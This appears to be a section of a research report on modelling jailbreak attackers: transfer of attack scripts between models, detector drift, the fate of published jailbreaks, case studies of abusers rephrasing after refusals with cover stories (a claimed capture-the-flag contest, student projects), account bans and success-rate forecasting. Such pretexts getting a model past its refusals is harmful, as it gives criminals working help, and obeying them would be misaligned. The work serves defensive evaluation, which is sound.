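A transfer rate can look impressive simply because the target is easy to attack. If A is the model where the script first worked and B is the new target, the transfer rate is

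$$P(\text{works on B}\mid\text{works on A}),$$

and a fair reader would compare it with $P(\text{works on B})$, the success rate of *all* the program's scripts on the new target. For SEMA on GPT-4.1 mini that was already 83.3%. In all six cases, knowing that a script had worked on another model raised its chance of success by only 7 to 9 points. Most of the high transfer rate therefore reflects how well SEMA's scripts work on these models in general.

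Other programs' attacks transferred less reliably. ADV-LLM writes single messages and had been trained on a Llama model. Of its AdvBench attacks that succeeded against Qwen, 70.1% also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 7.9% worked on GPT-4.1 mini.

The results for two adaptive programs, Crescendo and GOAT, come closer to the situation of someone who copies an attack. The other models received the messages these programs had written for GPT-4.1 mini, whether or not the messages had worked there. Crescendo succeeded on 48.5% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1 mini and on about 35% against both Qwen and Llama. GOAT's success rate fell from 31.9% on GPT-4.1 mini to 27.5% on Qwen and 8.5% on Llama. Some adaptive conversations thus keep most of their effectiveness when reused as scripts, while others depend heavily on the model they were written for.

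The models in these transfer tests were small or fairly old, and programs that had practised only on Llama did much worse against newer models. But CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) describes jailbreaks that attackers found on small open-weight models and then worked on frontier systems. It gives no success rates, but even a low rate could matter, because an attacker can search on a downloaded model for as long as they like without risking an account ban and send only the finished script to the commercial chatbot.

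### How long a published jailbreak keeps working

Once a jailbreak is public, the developer can read it too and respond. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues say that the safety training of deployed models often lags behind the newest jailbreaks by months or more. A separate detector that checks incoming messages is much quicker to update.

Researchers tested how often a detector needs updating, using 3,900 jailbreak messages and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users shared universal jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. A detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Jailbreaks changed over that time, but the old detector still recognised more than nine in ten.

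Because the change was gradual, the detector could keep up by retraining every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels. In a stricter test, where it could wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless messages, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Self-training works less well against completely new kinds of attack, so the researchers built a second system for those. It tests whether a suspicious message contains a universal jailbreak by combining the message's exploit with other harmful requests and checking whether a model answers them. This system missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector but caught some new ones that the detector had missed.

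These results favour the developer because the data are from 2023 and the researchers assumed that attackers would not redesign their jailbreaks to get past the detector. That assumption is realistic for attackers who copy existing jailbreaks, but not for those who write them.

The study also measured whether a detector recognised jailbreaks, not how long each one kept working on a chatbot. There is little direct evidence on how long they last. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 provides one timeline, but it includes a political negotiation and the model was offline throughout, so it doesn't show how long a jailbreak survives on a chatbot that people are still using. Reed (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* that the US government told Anthropic it knew of a way to jailbreak the model and imposed export controls.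 Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak justified this, but withdrew the model for all users because it could not exclude only foreign nationals. An official quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's handling of vulnerabilities. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

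A better measurement would take newly published jailbreaks and send each one to a commercial chatbot several times a day until it stopped working. The average working life matters because new jailbreaks keep arriving. Suppose that people publish λ new jailbreaks a week, at random times, and that each works for an average of $L$ weeks. At any moment an average of $\lambda L$ will be working, and the chance that a copier can find at least one is

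$$1-e^{-\lambda L}.$$

If a new jailbreak appears every two weeks and each lasts two weeks, that chance is 63%. It falls to 13% if the developer closes each one in two days. The figures are illustrative, but they show that a developer can hinder attackers who copy jailbreaks by responding quickly, even without making new jailbreaks harder to find.

### Falling scores on static test sets

A static test set is a collection of old scripts. Its attack success rate (ASR) estimates how a chatbot would fare against people who copy those scripts. This is useful because a developer should notice if an update lets an old jailbreak work again. But the score can fall from one model to the next for reasons that have little to do with how well the newer model resists new attacks.

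The developer may have trained the model or its filters on those messages or similar ones. That may be why the well-known templates in Franco's tests almost never worked on Opus 4.8. A score can also fall without any fix. If testers choose scripts because they worked once, the set starts with an ASR of 100% by construction. Zahran and colleagues found that changing only the date lowered such a score to between 68% and 85%. Few of the evaluation tools in use would reveal this, since none of the eleven they examined fixes the date by default.

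After retraining against GPT-5.4, SEMA produced scripts that succeeded against that model nearly eight times as often on AdvBench as its earlier scripts had. A tester who had kept only the earlier scripts would have concluded that the model was fairly secure.

New attacks also remain easy to find on commercial chatbots. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. To find out whether a lower static score means the new model is more robust, a tester can run a fresh adaptive search against both the old and new models, with the same budget for each. If the old scripts fail on the new model but the search succeeds as often as before, the developer has blocked particular scripts without fixing the underlying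 weakness.

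## Which kind of attacker do real abusers resemble?

Real abusers rarely fit either definition exactly. In some of the best-documented cases, a person sends a request, rewords it when the chatbot refuses, and keeps reusing the version that worked. Most of the evidence comes from published chat logs, which cover many ordinary users but little serious crime, and from AI companies' reports on banned accounts, which cover serious crime but only by people the companies caught.

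These records show four kinds of behaviour, and each resembles a different laboratory test. One person may move between them in a single afternoon.

| Behaviour | Does the person react to replies? | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | No, except by giving up | Plain requests, sent once |
| Pastes a known script | No, except by switching scripts | Static test set of public jailbreaks |
| Rephrases after a refusal | Yes | Adaptive attacker with a small budget |
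| Works in an organised group with its own tools or many accounts | Sometimes | Large budget, with both fixed scripts and adaptive attacks |

### Asking directly

Many abusers need no jailbreak because their requests look ordinary. Google's threat intelligence group regularly reports on how criminal and state-backed hackers use Gemini and other AI systems. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that hackers most often use chatbots as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. The February edition (2026) gives examples. An Iranian state-backed group used Gemini to look for official email addresses and translate text. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used it to look up technical jobs and salaries at defence companies. Both groups were preparing to deceive people, but a salesperson or a job seeker might have asked for the same things.

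An ASR doesn't capture this kind of misuse, because HarmBench and similar collections contain openly harmful requests, and a judge would rightly mark a list of salaries as harmless. Whether the attacker can adapt also makes no difference if the chatbot never refuses. A developer has to recognise such users from their wider activity.

Some malware makes similar requests automatically. Google found a program that sent Gemini a fixed request for computer code and used the reply to download and run more malware. Google judged that the request was unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

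Ordinary users mostly seem to ask directly too, at least in the largest public record of their behaviour. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who agreed to the release of their conversations. They published about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses, their proxy for users. At least one of two automatic filters flagged about 276,000 of the users' messages (10.5%) as toxic. The seven most prominent jailbreak prompts appeared 9,845 times in total, so flagged messages outnumbered them 28 to one.

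This ratio probably overstates how many people asked directly. Some of the flagged messages may have come later in conversations that began with a jailbreak, and others may have contained less common jailbreaks. But even after a large correction, many users would still have asked directly.

### Pasting a known script

Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts in their logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online. In total, 531 users sent the best known, "Do Anything Now", 2,337 times. It succeeded 15.8% of the time, where success meant that either filter flagged the chatbot's reply. The users could read the replies and try as often as they liked.

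The other six prompts succeeded much more often, between 38% and 71% of the time. The average for all seven, weighted by how often people used them, was about 52%. Pasting a script was therefore an effective way to get toxic text from a 2023 chatbot. It would probably work far less often now, since Franco's well-known templates almost never succeeded against recent Claude models.

The filters are a rough measure of success. They detect sexual, hateful or violent language, so they could miss calm and accurate instructions for fraud. They could also flag a reply that quotes an offensive phrase while declining to continue. And because people can attach "Do Anything Now" to any question, some of the prompt's apparent failures may have been harmless answers to harmless questions.

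The logs also suggest that copiers drop scripts that don't work. "Do Anything Now" had the lowest success rate and the fewest uses per user, about 4.4, and the prompt with the second-lowest success rate had the second-fewest, about 4.9. Another prompt, which succeeded 62% of the time, had only 211 users, but they sent it about 18 times each. Seven prompts are too few to establish a pattern, and people may have used them for different purposes. Still, choosing among existing scripts is a form of learning between attempts, even for users who don't write their own.

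Some people write and refine the scripts that others can copy. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. They gathered jailbreaks from public forums such as Reddit and Discord and grouped similar ones together, as described in *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They found 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. They also found that jailbreaks were moving from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts, where a visitor can copy one without following the discussion.

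Some people pay for a jailbreak instead of copying one. Google described underground services whose sellers advertised an independent AI model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers may not know that a jailbreak is involved. To the commercial model's developer, the traffic would look like one jailbreak used for many different requests.

Malware can also carry a fixed script. Google analysed an Android program that controls a victim's phone with help from Gemini. Its built-in prompt gives the model a harmless role to get past the safety filters. The program then sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, follows the reply, and repeats. It adapts constantly to the phone, but the part of the prompt meant to defeat the safeguards stays the same. If Gemini began to refuse, the malware's operators would have to rewrite that part.

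### Rephrasing after a refusal

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the clearest published example of an attacker adapting. A hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would be unsafe. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a "capture-the-flag" contest, in which security enthusiasts legally attack practice systems, and Gemini gave useful help.

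According to Google, the hacker seemed to learn from this and opened many later requests with the same story, including requests for help with phishing, exploiting particular software, and setting up hidden access to web servers. The hacker changed approach once, after the refusal, and then reused the new approach as a script. A test that allowed only adaptive attacks or only fixed messages would miss part of this behaviour.

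The hacker could see only Gemini's ordinary replies. Google's analysts read the exchange and concluded that the answer could help someone exploit a system, which they counted as success. They did not report the number of attempts, so the case provides no success rate.

Other abusers reacted to refusals in similar ways. Google also reported that an Iranian state-backed group developing malware met refusals from Gemini and used several cover stories, such as being a student with a final project. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models described Russian-speaking malware developers who, when ChatGPT refused their direct requests, instead obtained pieces of code with legitimate uses that they could assemble themselves.

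Refusals sometimes reduce what an abuser gets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write material for a radio station. The propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out political bias in a system for scoring the station's staff, the propagandist gave the criteria neutral names and kept the system.

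The first of these exchanges would be hard to score, because the propagandist adapted and obtained usable propaganda, but without the named targets that made the original request so dangerous. The attacking programs in earlier experiments also moved towards milder requests, and their judges counted this as failure, although a propagandist may be satisfied with the milder version.

Persistent attackers don't always succeed. Google reported that a China-based group used Gemini several days a week for coding, research and other technical work. Gemini helped with some of this but did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules.

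All these abusers resemble an adaptive attacker with a modest budget. They read a refusal, think of a more acceptable reason for asking, and try again. The published accounts of these cases describe nothing like the search program Nasr and colleagues used, which could send up to 800 queries per scenario. An adaptive test with a few turns and a language model that writes plausible reasons for asking would come closer to what these abusers do.

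### Organised groups and large budgets

An organised group can be hard to stop even if its requests are repetitive, because it can make so many attempts. In May 2026 Google described groups linked to China that used automated tools to open chatbot accounts or to combine many accounts behind a single connection. Some of these tools also help users avoid usage limits and fees. Bans are less of a deterrent to a group that can replace its accounts cheaply.

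OpenAI had described a similar habit in June 2025. A Russian-speaking malware developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned the account. The developer learned between conversations, but no single account showed the whole project.

Other abusers use accounts that belong to someone else. Anthropic found that a French-speaking activist had spent a month attacking political parties and media organisations with stolen access keys. The activist switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The developer might then see one harmful request among thousands of legitimate ones and suspect the wrong person.

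These resources weaken limits on attempts, whether or not the group adapts. In the Gemini experiment by Kramár and colleagues, independent repetition worked better than a program that revised its messages. A group with many accounts could exploit this by sending one message repeatedly until it worked. A tester who allows ten attempts because a ban would normally follow should therefore ask how many accounts the attacker can obtain.

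Much of the work such groups give chatbots is routine. In the influence campaigns that Anthropic investigated, operators reused files of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and some ran software that called Claude in fixed batches. A French advertising company produced material for about 70 fake news websites this way, asking for the same output format in every request. These operators had little reason to improvise because their instructions already worked.

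The same groups may adapt much more actively when attacking their victims. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to check whether security software had detected its malware. If it had, the agents changed and retested the malware until the software no longer detected it. This was a fast adaptive attack on security software, but it is not evidence that the operators used a similar process to get past Claude's refusals.

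A different group combined searching and repeating. According to Anthropic, Russian-speaking criminals found a way to steal access keys from one AI company's automated testing system. They then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, making small changes for each. They also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all failed.

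### What the logs and reports leave out

None of this evidence shows what share of abusers adapt. WildChat's count of jailbreaks began with known prompts, so it could find people who copied them but not people who wrote their own. Jin and colleagues argue that malicious users often keep working jailbreaks private, and that public discussion of jailbreaks has become more secretive. If they are right, counts based on public prompts would miss a growing share of the people who adapt.

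The people in the logs were also unusual. They had chosen a free research service that required no account, and had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. A person planning a serious crime would have good reason to avoid such a service. The lack of accounts may also have attracted people who wanted to experiment. Jin and colleagues say that anonymous public services typically have a higher rate of jailbreak attempts than commercial ones.

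Zhao and colleagues report that 88.5% of the toxic user messages were sexual, according to one of the two filters, which sorted messages by type. That filter flagged 6.05% of all user messages, so only about 0.7% were toxic in some other way. After a refusal, someone looking for erotic fiction could behave quite differently from someone looking for help with a weapon. The first can tell immediately whether a jailbreak has worked and loses little if it fails, while the second may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct and may fear arrest.

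Company reports have the opposite problem. They cover serious abusers, but the cases are not a random sample. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic had enough detail to classify.

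If adaptive abusers are more or less likely to be caught than others, a developer's report can badly misrepresent how common they are. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 abusers adapt. If repeated refusals draw attention, the developer might catch half of those who adapt and 5% of the rest. Adaptive abusers would then make up 50 of the 95 cases in its report, or 53%, although they are only 10% of all abusers. If they were instead better at hiding, the developer might catch 5% of them and 20% of the others, and they would make up only 5 of 185 cases, or 2.7%. These numbers are invented, but either situation is plausible, and the published reports don't show which is closer to the truth.

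The answer also depends on whether one counts users or attempts. "Do Anything Now" had the most users of the seven jailbreaks, but another prompt with fewer than half as many users appeared 1.7 times as often. A few heavy users can account for most attempts, but someone who appears only once could still do the most damage.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers argued about realistic attackers well before chatbots became popular. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most work on attacks against image classifiers studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. Typical studies assumed that the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, but someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers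 to state what the attacker wants, what they can do, and why they would accept the test's limits.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) made a related argument in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, citing evidence that people usually defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics rather than the mathematical methods in research papers. They recommended threat models based on cost, since a real attacker will not use a difficult attack when an easy one works.

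The chatbot cases mostly fit this description. The hacker who claimed to be in a contest needed only one plausible sentence, and the activist with stolen keys did not have to pay for access. Google wrote in May 2026 that it had not seen attackers make a breakthrough in defeating the core security of leading models. The attackers were instead targeting the software around the models, much as the attacker described by Gilmer and colleagues would knock down the sign.

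Defenders of stronger tests reply that attackers change when defences do, that a few skilled attackers may cause most of the harm, and that AI agents are making it easy to adapt.

#### Do attackers change when defences do?

An attacker's present behaviour depends partly on present safeguards. Suppose that a successful attack is worth $V$ to an abuser, that a script works with probability $p_s$ and an adaptive attack with probability $p_a$, and that adapting costs an extra $c$ in time and effort. Adapting is worthwhile when

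$$(p_a-p_s)\,V>c.$$

Let $V$ be 100 and $c$ be 20. If scripts work 50% of the time and adaptive attacks 60%, adapting gains only 10, which is less than $c$, so the abuser uses scripts. The developer then blocks the known scripts, which cuts the success rate of scripts to 5% and of adaptive attacks to 40%. Adapting now gains 35, which is more than $c$, so the abuser switches. A developer who expected everyone to keep using scripts would predict that the abuser's success rate falls from 50% to 5%, but it falls only to 40%.

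The numbers are illustrative, but real abusers have made changes like these. Some invent cover stories after refusals, some automate sign-ups to prepare for account bans, and the Russian espionage group rebuilds its malware as soon as security software detects it. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) predicts that attackers will keep adapting, as they have throughout the history of computer security.

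However, abusers often change very little. After the contest case, Google said it had strengthened both Gemini and its filters against such attacks. Yet in February 2026 it described a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher, and in May it described another that told Gemini to act as a security expert. Attackers were still using a simple cover story at least six months after Google had published a warning about it. These were different groups, so the cases don't show how the original hacker responded.

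Some abusers may not adapt at all. In WildChat, the share of chatbot replies that the filters flagged dropped sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update. The share kept falling over the following months, but it should have recovered if most users had quickly found new jailbreaks. However, users could have moved to another chatbot instead, in which case the update would have protected one service without preventing much misuse overall.

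#### Do a few skilled attackers cause most of the harm?

If they do, the average abuser's behaviour matters less, and a developer should test against the most capable ones. Guru and colleagues provide some evidence. They gave each of the 832 banned accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the contribution of AI, and the actual or possible impact. The strongest sign of high risk was using Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) did this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

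This doesn't establish that the 54 caused most of the harm. They account for about 8% of the total score, only slightly more than their share of the accounts. But adding up the scores reveals little about how real damage is distributed, because each score measures how concerning an account was and cannot exceed 100, while one attack can do thousands of times more damage than another.

Individual cases show that one person or small group can do a lot of harm. The activist with stolen keys got inside at least 14 organisations, according to Anthropic. Someone linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic selected these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how often harm is this concentrated.

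The evidence that such attackers must be *skilled* is weaker. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The highest-risk account belonged to an espionage group that had used Claude to run most stages of its attacks. The group used a similar range of techniques to many medium-risk accounts, but had connected them so that the AI could carry them out in sequence.

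Skill at hacking is also different from skill at jailbreaking. An experienced spy may use a very simple cover story, while a teenager with no criminal plans may spend months perfecting a jailbreak for fun. If the teenager publishes it, the spy can use it to do harm without learning to adapt. This is a reason to test against strong adaptive attackers, even if most harmful users only copy jailbreaks from others.

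#### Are AI agents making it cheap to adapt?

In the inequality above, a lower $c$ makes adapting worthwhile for more people. If $c$ in the example fell from 20 to 5, the abuser would adapt even before the developer blocked any scripts. A language model can already do the adapting, since most of the adaptive programs described earlier use one to write their messages.

Criminals have begun to use agents for similar work against other targets. SecurityWeek reported that a criminal group used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and access keys in less than six hours. The operation compromised thousands of credentials. According to CyberInsider, the agents corrected errors and changed internet addresses without waiting for a person, but Google had not yet seen agents find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in real systems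 entirely on their own.

By November 2026, Google had found attackers using AI systems to monitor software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update had repaired, and build an attack on that flaw without human involvement (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*). Anyone slow to install the update would be vulnerable. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from basic prompting to systems in which several agents work together.

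These agents adapt to computer errors, security products and software updates. None of the operations described above used agents to search automatically for jailbreaks. The evidence that this would take little human effort comes from laboratories, where programs such as SEMA-Auto and Franco's tree search run without human help once started. Criminals who can direct an agent to repair malware could probably direct one to reword refused requests, if the agent's own model complied or had no safeguards.

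Most of the hackers Anthropic banned were not yet using AI adaptively. Guru and colleagues found that 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware before an attack, and far fewer used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. But the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their year of data, so a threat model based on the first six months would have been out of date by the end of the study. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

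Developers could measure adaptation from their own records. They could take a random sample of refused harmful requests and count how many users left, sent the same message again, reworded it, or tried a known jailbreak, and how many got the help they had asked for. Starting from refusals would avoid the bias of studying only banned accounts, though it would still miss people who were never refused or who returned under another account. Repeating the count after each new safeguard would show how many abusers adapt to it and how long they take.

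## How can attack success rates be turned into an estimate of misuse risk?

A developer could use records of what people do after a refusal to learn who is attacking its chatbot, but not to predict how much harm to expect. Estimating harm also requires the number of tries each person makes, the chance that a ban stops them, the value of the answers they get, and the damage they can do with those answers. Testers can measure success over a given number of tries fairly well, but most of the other inputs are guesses.

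### From a few tries to many

Testers can rarely send every harmful request thousands of times, but an abuser with a simple program may do so for a request they care about. The tester therefore has to extrapolate from a few tries to many. The repetition formula does this for a single request whose success probability is known. It is inaccurate if the tester applies it to the average success rate of a whole list, because some requests are much harder than others. The easy ones succeed within the first few tries, and the attacker uses the remaining tries on the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes how the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially for each request, while the average of that chance over many requests usually shrinks more slowly.

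Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this with a method called SABER. They assume that success probabilities vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its average is α/(α+β), and a small α means that many requests almost never succeed. The tester sends each request a modest number of times, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The predicted success rate after N tries is then

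$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Each fraction in the product is the chance that the next try fails on a request that has already resisted $j$ tries.

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 4.5. The first try succeeds on 10% of requests. The second try succeeds on 8.3% of the requests on which the first failed, and the tenth succeeds on 3.6% of those on which the first nine failed. ASR@10 is about 45%, whereas a tester who assumed that all requests were equally difficult would have predicted 65%. For 100 tries, the model predicts 80%, and the assumption of equal difficulty gives almost exactly 100%. With this α, an attacker who has already made many tries must increase the total about fourfold to halve the share of requests on which every try has failed.

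Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack program, target model (Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4.1 mini) and judge. From 100 tries at each of 159 HarmBench requests, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which extrapolated each request's observed success rate separately, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method assumes that a request that has failed 100 times will never succeed, a weakness shared by the estimate of repeated attacks on Gemini. SABER's largest error was about six points, and its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 cases, so a developer relying on it would more often underestimate the risk than overestimate it.

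The attack with the highest success rate on a single try may not be the most dangerous. In the experiments against GPT-4.1 mini, one program succeeded less often than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

#### What the extrapolation assumes

SABER's accuracy depends on how well a Beta distribution fits the data. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the same model to a different attack and found that it fitted badly, because some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others succeeded very rarely. The basic model also implies that every request will eventually succeed, but if a filter reliably blocks 20% of requests, ASR@N cannot exceed 80%, however many tries the attacker makes. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for this case.

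A tester can work out how much of a forecast comes from the assumed shape. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that if a share $s$ of requests resists $n$ tries, the share that resists a larger number $N$ lies between $s^{N/n}$ and $s$. In the illustration, 55% of requests resist ten tries, so ASR@100 could be anywhere from 45% to 99.8%. The low figure applies if the requests that resisted ten tries would resist any number, and the high one if all requests are equally difficult. SABER's forecast of 80% depends on the shape it assumes. The full count of successes for each request can narrow the range, but testing more requests with the same number of tries doesn't generally remove the ambiguity.

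Singh and Singh checked how much this matters using data on maths and coding problems, with 10,000 tries at each problem. Even with unlimited problems, 16 tries at each would have left the share still unsolved after 1,000 tries uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in one case and more than 2,600 in another. In a third case, a Beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. Only about 0.2% of problems were still unsolved, so the forecast success rate was wrong by about 0.2 percentage points, but a developer worried about a few exceptionally dangerous requests might still care about it.

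Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded also affect the forecast. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unaltered requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model graded the answers.

Attackers who adapt break SABER's assumption that tries are independent. Later tries may succeed more often than the formula predicts if attackers learn from failures, or less often if they persist in one conversation. A tester can partly avoid the problem by counting each whole adaptive conversation as one try and starting the next without any memory of it. The forecast then applies to attackers who repeat the same procedure, but not to those who improve it between conversations.

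#### Many different messages

SABER forecasts the results of repeated tries at the same requests. A deployed chatbot also receives vast numbers of different messages, and the most effective may be too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test message was to draw out harmful information. They then used the ten highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of messages.

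In one study, 86% of misuse forecasts made from 900 messages were within a factor of ten of the true risk from 90,000. A developer can use such a forecast to spot a danger that a small test missed, but it is imprecise. If the forecast is 1%, a tenfold error would make the true value 0.1% or 10%. The forecasts also cover only open-loop attackers who draw their messages from the same source as the test.

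### How much do bans help?

The forecasts above let the attacker keep trying, but a developer may close the account first. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability $d$. An attacker who neither succeeds nor loses the account is back where they started, so the probability $P$ of eventual success satisfies

$$P=p+(1-p)(1-d)P,$$

which gives

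$$P=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $d$ at 5%, the attacker eventually succeeds about 17% of the time. On average, they make about 17 tries before they either succeed or lose the account. With no bans, an attacker who made 200 tries would succeed 87% of the time.

The same ban policy has very different effects on weak and strong attackers. The table gives the probability of eventual success for invented values of $p$ and $d$.

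| Success per try | 1% chance of a ban per failure | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 60% | 99% | 97% | 88% |

Bans do little against an attacker who succeeds 60% of the time, because that attacker rarely fails often enough to be banned. The real difference may be even larger, since a skilled attacker can probably write less suspicious messages and so face a lower $d$.

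The formula covers a single harmful answer. An attacker with only one account who needs five answers, and has to find a new attack for each, would succeed about 0.013% of the time at $p$ = 1% and $d$ = 5%. But if the first success reveals a universal jailbreak, the other four answers may be easy to get, and multiplying the five probabilities would greatly understate the risk.

#### New accounts

An attacker who can open $m$ accounts, with the same chance $P$ of success on each, succeeds with probability $1-(1-P)^m$. In the example, five accounts raise the chance of success from 17% to 60%. Eleven raise it to 87%, the same as 200 tries without bans. The protection from bans therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to replace an account.

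Opening a fake account costs very little on many online services. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports the average price of the text-message check needed to open one. In the year to July 2025 it was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Even at the lower rate, the attacker in the example, who would need about six accounts on average, would spend less than $10 at the American price.

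These prices are averages across many kinds of platform, and a chatbot developer can make accounts much harder to replace. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks, because monitoring an account over time works only if the developer can tell that two sessions belong to the same person.

Some attackers can replace banned accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that sell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The customers in that investigation were AI companies copying Claude's abilities, not people planning violence. But the network also carried unrelated customers' requests, so a lone abuser might be able to buy similar access without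 setting up a network.

Developers can respond by looking for similar messages across all accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that this reduced the success rates of two existing attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time. A value of $d$ that a developer measures against today's attackers may therefore be too high for attackers who know how the monitoring works.

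### The mix of attackers

Once a developer has a success rate for each kind of attacker, the expected number of successful abusers is

$$S=\sum_g n_g q_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ and $q_g$ is the chance that one of them eventually succeeds, after any retries and bans. No published record gives the real proportions, so the numbers below are invented.

| Group | People | Share who succeed | Successes |
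|---|---|---|---|
| Send old scripts | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 |
| Rephrase after a refusal | 1,900 | 5% | 95 |
| Skilled adaptive attackers | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.95% | 195 |

A developer who tested only with old scripts would apply the 0.5% rate to everyone and expect 50 successes, about a quarter of the true number. One who tested only with skilled attackers would expect 6,000, about 30 times too many. These errors could occur even if each test accurately measured the success rate of the attackers it imitated.

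The total number of successes depends heavily on how many attackers are skilled. If 100 more of the 10,000 people were skilled instead of using old scripts, successes would rise by about 60, or 30%. A survey or a sample of chat logs could easily miss a group that makes up 1% of abusers.

Sharing attack methods matters even more. If one skilled attacker publishes a method that also works 60% of the time for the 8,000 people who send scripts, that group alone would have 4,800 successes, and the total would rise from 195 to 4,955. The developer who tested only with skilled attackers would then overestimate the total by only about 20%, while the developer who tested only old scripts would underestimate it by a factor of almost 100.

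Even if only 5% of the script users get the method before the developer blocks it, their successes rise from 40 to 278, more than all three groups previously had combined. A short delay in blocking the method can therefore add more successes than the static test's rates would predict for all three groups.

An average can hide this kind of risk. If there is a 10% chance each year that such a method reaches all the script users, the expected number of successes is about 670. But the developer would see about 195 in most years and nearly 5,000 in a year when the method spreads. Someone planning for the worst year needs both figures.

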